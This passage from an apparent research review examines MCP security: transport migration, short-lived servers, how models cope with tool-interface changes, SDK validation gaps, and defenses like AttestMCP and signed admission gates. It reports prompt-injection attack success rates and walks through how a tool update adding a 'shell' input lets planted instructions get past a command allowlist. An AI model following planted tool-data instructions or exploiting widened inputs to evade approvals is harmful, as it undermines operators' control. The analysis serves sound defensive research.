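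Logins make outside inspection harder too. Of the 76 servers, 63 blocked Sohail's scanner from seeing their tools, so he could check only the seven open ones for malicious tool descriptions, and he found none. Kraishan read source code instead. He found no hidden instructions of the well-known kinds in any of the 14,353 servers, though his search patterns would miss well-disguised ones.

### The move away from HTTP+SSE

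Continued use of the old web transport is the most direct measure of how quickly deployed software follows a change in MCP. The maintainers replaced HTTP+SSE with Streamable HTTP in March 2025, and a researcher can tell which of the two a program uses.

Guo and colleagues have published two counts of the transports used by the same 341 clients, but the counts are not directly comparable. The first gave each client a single label, classing 194 clients (56.9 percent) as using HTTP+SSE, 130 as using stdio and 17 as using something else. A revised version of the paper counted every transport a client supported. It reported that 339 clients supported stdio and 95 (27.9 percent) supported Streamable HTTP as of August 2025.

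A client counted in the 56.9 percent could therefore also be counted in the 27.9 percent, so the two figures are not shares of the same whole. The number of stdio clients rose from 130 to 339 between the two counts, so giving each client a single label had left out much of what the clients could do. The revised paper's introduction still repeats the 56.9 percent, but the 27.9 percent is the better guide to migration.

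Five months after the maintainers replaced HTTP+SSE, Guo and colleagues found the new transport in more than a quarter of clients, which is not especially slow. They call it slow, but they date the deprecation of HTTP+SSE to November 2024, when MCP introduced it.

Newer data on servers show a much more complete switch to the new transport. Bloomberry found in March 2026 that 93 percent of servers used Streamable HTTP and 7 percent still used HTTP+SSE. This study counted servers and the earlier one counted clients, so the two don't form a single trend. Still, if most clients had been unable to use the new transport, operators would have had a strong reason to keep the old one.

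Clients have been slower to drop HTTP+SSE than servers have. In July 2026, most clients in Zuplo's compatibility matrix could still use it. Keeping the old code lets a client reach the remaining old servers and may take the developer very little work.

If Bloomberry's sample is typical, nearly all remote servers changed transport within a year. Routing security and email authentication took about a decade or more to reach half of their users. But the transport change, like the later removal of sessions, made servers easier to run, so we can't infer from it how quickly operators would adopt a rule that mainly protects others.

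### Servers that disappear within days

Lock-in depends on a lasting installed base, and Padilla's results suggest that much of MCP's is short-lived. Of the 464 servers he confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6 percent) no longer responded as MCP servers on July 24.

The servers are probably a mix of short-lived experiments and stable services. If all of them were equally likely to disappear, fewer than one in 200 would be left after a month at that rate. Padilla suggests that many of the missing servers were temporary previews, automated tests or programs on developers' laptops.

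Some of the apparent turnover may be an artifact of the scans. Between the second and third runs, the number of candidate addresses rose by 13 percent, while the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464. Padilla's totals also imply that he found at most 212 servers in the first two runs and that 151 of them were missing from both later runs. Either servers disappear even faster than the 41.6 percent figure suggests, or his scanner often failed to recognize working ones. A server on a laptop that was asleep on July 24 would also be counted as gone.

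The most dangerous servers lasted longer. Between the last two runs, 22 percent of the servers Padilla rated critical disappeared (9 of 41), compared with 43 percent of the others (184 of 423). He thinks people were using the critical ones for real work. If so, average turnover overstates how quickly the worst risks go away.

New servers also aren't necessarily more secure than the ones they replace. According to Padilla, a common setup command produces a web server without authentication unless the developer adds it. Kraishan likewise blames templates and frameworks that make an exposed server the easiest kind to build. Because developers keep copying it, a weak convention can survive even if no individual server lasts a week.

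That kind of persistence should be easier to end than ordinary lock-in. The maintainers of a template can change its default without asking existing operators to do anything, and fast turnover would then spread the safer version. Padilla recommends that SDKs turn on OAuth by default for web servers. He compares MCP with the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which once accepted network connections without authentication by default and left many users exposed.

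### Whether older servers lag behind newer ones

If compatibility keeps servers from becoming more secure, those built for older versions of MCP should be less secure than those built for newer versions. Of these studies, only Kraishan's makes this kind of comparison. He found at least one high-severity problem in the code of 44.2 percent of the 308 servers that declared HTTP+SSE, compared with 12.3 percent of those that declared Streamable HTTP.

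He also found that, with size, popularity and several other factors held constant, a repository about 2.7 times as old as another had 38 percent higher odds of a high-severity problem. This is consistent with early habits persisting in early software. But it doesn't show why the owners didn't change them, and an older repository has had more time to accumulate mistakes of every kind.

Kraishan's evidence for the obvious alternative explanation, neglect, is mixed. Archived repositories, whose owners have formally stopped work, had more problems. Repositories changed in the past 180 days were not reliably safer than the rest, but he had few inactive ones to compare them with, because half of all repositories had changed within 16 days of his snapshot. A recent change may also have nothing to do with security.

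None of the studies compares the security of live servers by the protocol version they support. Sohail recorded the version for his seven open servers, but he gave full compliance credit for any version since November 2024, including the one without an authorization framework. The one study that followed a registry over time, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), covers 89 days and measures changes in descriptions, not whether servers added a login.

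There is also no scan yet of how many servers have adopted the July 2026 revision. According to GitHub (2026), MCP now has official conformance tests, which a coding agent can use to check its own work as it updates a server. Better agents may therefore make it easier to leave an old version, at least for servers that still have someone to run the agent.

The evidence against lock-in is strongest for missing logins. In Bloomberry's data, 38.7 percent of servers had no authentication and only 7 percent used the old transport. If both percentages describe the same set of servers, at least 31.7 percent had the new transport and no login. The real overlap may differ somewhat, because Bloomberry couldn't determine every server's authentication method. The new transport, Streamable HTTP, arrived in the same revision as MCP's first OAuth rules, so the operators of these servers were already using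 software written after those rules. Dependence on the old transport can't have kept them from adding a login. Some had nothing to protect, and others probably never got around to adding one.

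## Experiments on the cost of changing agent interfaces

In the earlier worked example, operators stayed on an old protocol because of the cost of switching and because they would lose contact with everyone who hadn't switched. Both problems might shrink when the user of an interface is a language model.

An ordinary program has the tool's name and fields written into its code. If a calendar server renames the field "date" to "day", every program that sends "date" fails until someone edits it. A model receives the current tool description each time, so it can write "day" without anyone editing the host's code. It can also work with one server that uses the old name and another that uses the new one. If models do this reliably, server developers can correct a bad interface without waiting for others to update their code.

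The argument applies only to what the model reads. Ordinary code still handles transport and login, so a model can't switch its host from DCR to CIMD by reading a description.

### How often tools change

MCP server developers change their tools a great deal. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the initial tools and deprecated (apparently meaning removed) another 22.1 percent, for a total of 54.6 percent.

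This observation suggests that individual tools are not locked in, though the protocol beneath them may be. It covers only the servers, not what happened to the people using them. A model can adapt to a renamed field, but it can't use a server that doesn't respond. Liu and colleagues also tested remote servers on Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent.

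### Whether models cope

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) ran the most direct test of renaming in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 requests that each needed one tool call, then changed the interface without changing what the tool did.

| Change to the interface | Correct calls before | Correct calls after |
|---|---|---|
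| Outdated examples or marketing language in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered fields | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| A similar-looking tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

Changing the fields reduced the number of correct answers by about two in 300, while adding a single similar tool reduced it by about fourteen. A program with the old field names in its code would have failed whenever a required field was renamed.

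Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried a repair step, in which ordinary code checks the model's call against the current list of fields and returns any errors to the model for a second attempt. It recovered 19 of the 22 requests that the model had answered correctly before the combined change and incorrectly after it. On a harder set of requests, it recovered 33 of 45. Asking the model again without showing it the errors helped very little.

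MCPEvol-Bench uses longer tasks, and its results look worse for models. Liu and colleagues ran the experiment as follows:

1. They collected 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and had a model write 201 tasks, which needed more than four tool calls on average.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the servers' code over several rounds, making one kind of change per round, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewording a description.
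3. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five.
4. Another model graded how well each attempt fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10.

Nine of the twelve models scored lower after five rounds than at the start. These six show the range:

| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
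| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The percentages refer to grades, so GPT-5.4 did not necessarily fail 13.7 percent more tasks. Llama did badly throughout, so its steadiness isn't a strength.

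In the three strongest models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by roughly a third, while invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly. In one task, a model had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. After an update, the tool's description included a note that station codes were available from another tool. The model looked up the codes and made only valid calls, but it searched just one station in each city, missed the other trains and scored 5.

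The experiment doesn't quite measure adaptation, though, because each attempt started afresh with the current descriptions and the models never had to switch from an earlier version. The tasks had also passed a check that the original tools could solve them, which favors the original servers. The experiment didn't include an ordinary program for comparison. Claude was supposed to preserve compatibility when it rewrote the code, so a script with fixed calls might have kept working without edits after many of the changes.

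Liu and colleagues tested real releases by running 86 tasks on current and older versions of 50 servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones. They take this as confirmation that change hurts performance, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on the newer versions. Perhaps models do best with whichever version the tasks suit.

Models can also keep using an old interface they have learned after it changes. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model that had learned tool use by imitating worked examples tended to call a renamed tool by its old name, while one trained by trial and error sometimes used the new name. Assistants that keep notes about a user's past tasks could have the same problem. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) describes adaptation in that situation as untested.

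Models seem to make small changes to tools much easier. They handle renaming best, although it is the change that most reliably breaks ordinary code.

### Updates that widen an agent's powers

When interfaces are easy to change, an update that breaks nothing may go unexamined. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool for running commands. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 added an input called "shell", which selects the program that interprets the command and can contain any text.

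Suppose a company had approved the tool with a rule that allows only certain commands:

1. The company's administrator wrote the rule after checking what each command does in the usual shell.
2. The server's developer releases the update. Every old call still works, so a compatibility check finds nothing wrong.
3. The host shows the model the new list of inputs and keeps the old approval.
4. The model can now choose the shell, and a planted instruction could influence its choice.
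5. The rule still checks the command but ignores the shell. An approved command can therefore go to a program that interprets it differently.

A model can use the new input as soon as it receives the description. With ordinary client software, a developer would first have had to write code to use the input, and might have thought about the rule while doing so.

Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026 and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that left all old calls valid. Of these, 412 (71 percent) let the tool accept something new. Most of these additions were minor, such as an extra filter, but at least 76 added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. Two packages accounted for most of these serious cases, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

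They also examined eight MCP clients, SDKs and scanners. They could determine the behavior of six, and none of those required a new approval when an approved tool began to accept more inputs. Visual Studio Code, for example, ties approvals to a tool's name, which the Desktop Commander update hadn't changed.

Their proposed rule keeps an approval only if the new version accepts no value that the old one would have rejected. By default it covers every input, because a server could give a dangerous one an innocent name. They counted how many new approvals different rules would have required for existing tools:

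| When the user must approve again | Requests |
|---|---|
| After any change to a tool's definition | 2,004 |
| After any change to its inputs | 1,197 |
| When old calls might stop working | 617 |
| When the tool might accept something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 |

SchemaCaps would have stopped all 412 widening changes, with 28 more approval requests than the compatibility rule. But it doesn't check for changes to descriptions, so it would have missed the altered one in the WhatsApp demonstration. Ameur and colleagues tested it against a script that always followed planted instructions, not a live model. They also worry that people would approve 645 requests without reading them.

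Even an unaltered call can become dangerous if the tool's version changes before the call runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found that version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private code repository when the call doesn't specify visibility, while version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If a model writes the call for 1.4.0 and the operator returns to 1.3.0 while the call is waiting for approval, the call creates a public repository. The model can't adapt because it has already written the call. In a test with an invented tool, all 12 calls that Kim and Kang held back during an update took on the new meaning.

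The defense records which version of the interface the model saw and allows a call to use a different version only if that call would have an equivalent effect. In a comparison planned in advance, it completed three harmless calls and blocked three that would have made something public. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six. Six calls are too few to estimate how often the defense would fail.

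### How an SDK becomes the real standard

Software built on an SDK usually accepts whatever the SDK accepts. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two most downloaded official SDKs with the November 2025 specification. They extracted the specification's rules, used exact matching and a language model to find code that seemed to omit them, and checked each suspected gap, in most cases by sending the SDK a message that broke the rule. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, including seven that appeared in both.

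Many of the 32 gaps are minor. Twenty-one are failures to check a format, such as accepting text that isn't a valid web address. The Python SDK also accepted 1001 for a setting that the specification limits to between 0 and 1. A few gaps are more serious, including the TypeScript SDK's failure to enforce an authorization requirement.

MCP's official test suite detected none of them, and both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks. The suite mostly sends correct messages and checks the replies, so it is unlikely to detect that a server also accepts incorrect messages.

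The gaps appear in deployed software. Sun and colleagues sent malformed web addresses in two descriptive fields to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, and all 32 accepted both. When they sent a malformed identifier in a request for data, 15 of the 21 servers that supported such requests rejected it, so developers can add their own checks where they see a need.

An SDK's leniency could become a convention without anyone choosing it. Suppose a client sends badly formed addresses, and its developer never learns of the mistake because every server they try accepts them. If other clients make the same mistake, adding the missing check later would break them all, so the maintainers have a reason to leave it out. Server bugs constrained the designers of TLS 1.3 in a similar way. Sun and colleagues show that the SDKs are lenient, but not that any client depends on that leniency.

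The SDKs' developers have confirmed the findings, which weaken the SDKs' fairly good result on the second test for lock-in. The SDKs adopt new features quickly but don't enforce every rule.

### Attacks with and without MCP

For MCP's conventions to count as locked in, a safer alternative must also exist. One candidate is direct integration, often called function calling, in which a developer connects tools to a model without a shared protocol. Two experiments compared it with MCP and reached opposite overall results.

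In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected the same tools to three models from 2024, with and without MCP, and ran 847 attack scenarios. They then repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol.

| Type of attack | Direct integration | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
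| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| A server sending its own requests to the model | Not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall success rate | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 scenarios on seven models. Attacks succeeded 73.5 percent of the time with function calling and 62.59 percent with MCP.

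The choice of attacks explains much of the disagreement. Gasmi and colleagues included conventional software attacks, such as malformed data and attempts to overload a system, and MCP did better on these because its tools run in separate servers. MCP did worse than function calling on attacks aimed at the model, 68.28 percent of which succeeded. Both experiments therefore found MCP weaker against manipulation of the model.

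The size of that weakness is uncertain. Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools, attack texts and prompts the same, but they didn't isolate which feature of MCP caused the difference. They also cite a "v1.0" specification from December 2024 that isn't among MCP's official versions. MCP's maintainers have since deprecated sampling, the feature used in the most successful attack.

Some results are relevant to the last step of the entrenchment objection, that stronger agents make old flaws more dangerous. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested ten models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often against weaker ones. Gasmi and colleagues found that reasoning models were easier to exploit even though they were better at detecting threats. A model that can't complete a complicated task for its user probably can't complete one for an attacker either. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier,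 and newer ones may resist attacks better.

### Defenses at the level of the protocol

AttestMCP gives servers signed certificates that list what they may do, labels each request with its origin and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers. Much of its benefit may come from restricting that flow. Maloyan and Namiot measured the effect of the restriction separately:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
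|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default before allowing a flow between servers, yet attacks between servers reportedly succeeded 8.7 percent of the time, the same rate as when the flow is blocked altogether. Its other protections might explain why the rate was no higher than with blocking. If the test in fact blocked the flow, the added security reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. Maloyan and Namiot also assumed that users read every request carefully, and they didn't test attacks designed to get around the defense.

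Signing an agent's tools does not reliably prevent leaks. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested a setup that signed and pinned its tools. The agent still passed on protected information in 3 of 15 runs with a harmless release, because a signature doesn't restrict where a tool's output may go. Germline, a system that labels tool output, had no such leaks in 15 runs and still completed all 99 steps of the ordinary workload. But the labels can be too cautious. When one remote tool handled both sensitive and public data, labels based on the worst case blocked all three attempts to post public information.

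The hardest part of such a defense may be agreeing on it. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a gate that his company, Enclawed, built for MCP. It admits only servers that the operator has approved, usually based on a signed statement, and allows only listed tools. The gate denied all 27,025 unlisted tool names that a model invented to get past it, which is expected because it matches names exactly. It works without changing MCP's messages, but Metere argues that the maintainers should still standardize it, because other companies' hosts don't recognize one company's signed statements and only the maintainers can settle on a common format.

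This is the coordination problem from the economic theory, in a case where the technology already exists. Maloyan and Namiot foresee the same problem for AttestMCP if most servers remain unsigned, because users will then choose the setting that accepts unsigned servers and lose most of the protection.

### Costs that a model can't absorb

Many of the controls that organizations add are less flexible than the model. If a mail server renamed "search_threads" to "find_threads", a model would probably cope, but a gate like Metere's would block the tool until an administrator updated the list, and any approval tied to the old name would lapse. Such controls can create extra work after a harmless name change yet miss a dangerous change to a tool's inputs.

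Changing how servers identify their callers takes much more work. A hospital that replaced its login system would have to issue new credentials, cancel the old ones and rewrite the rules on who may see which records. It might also have to renegotiate supplier contracts and repeat a security review. Coding agents can help with the software, but people have to make the decisions and take responsibility for them.

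None of these experiments measures those costs, and the design of MCPEvol-Bench excludes an important part of them. Liu and colleagues wanted servers that would run immediately, so they left out any that needed an API key.
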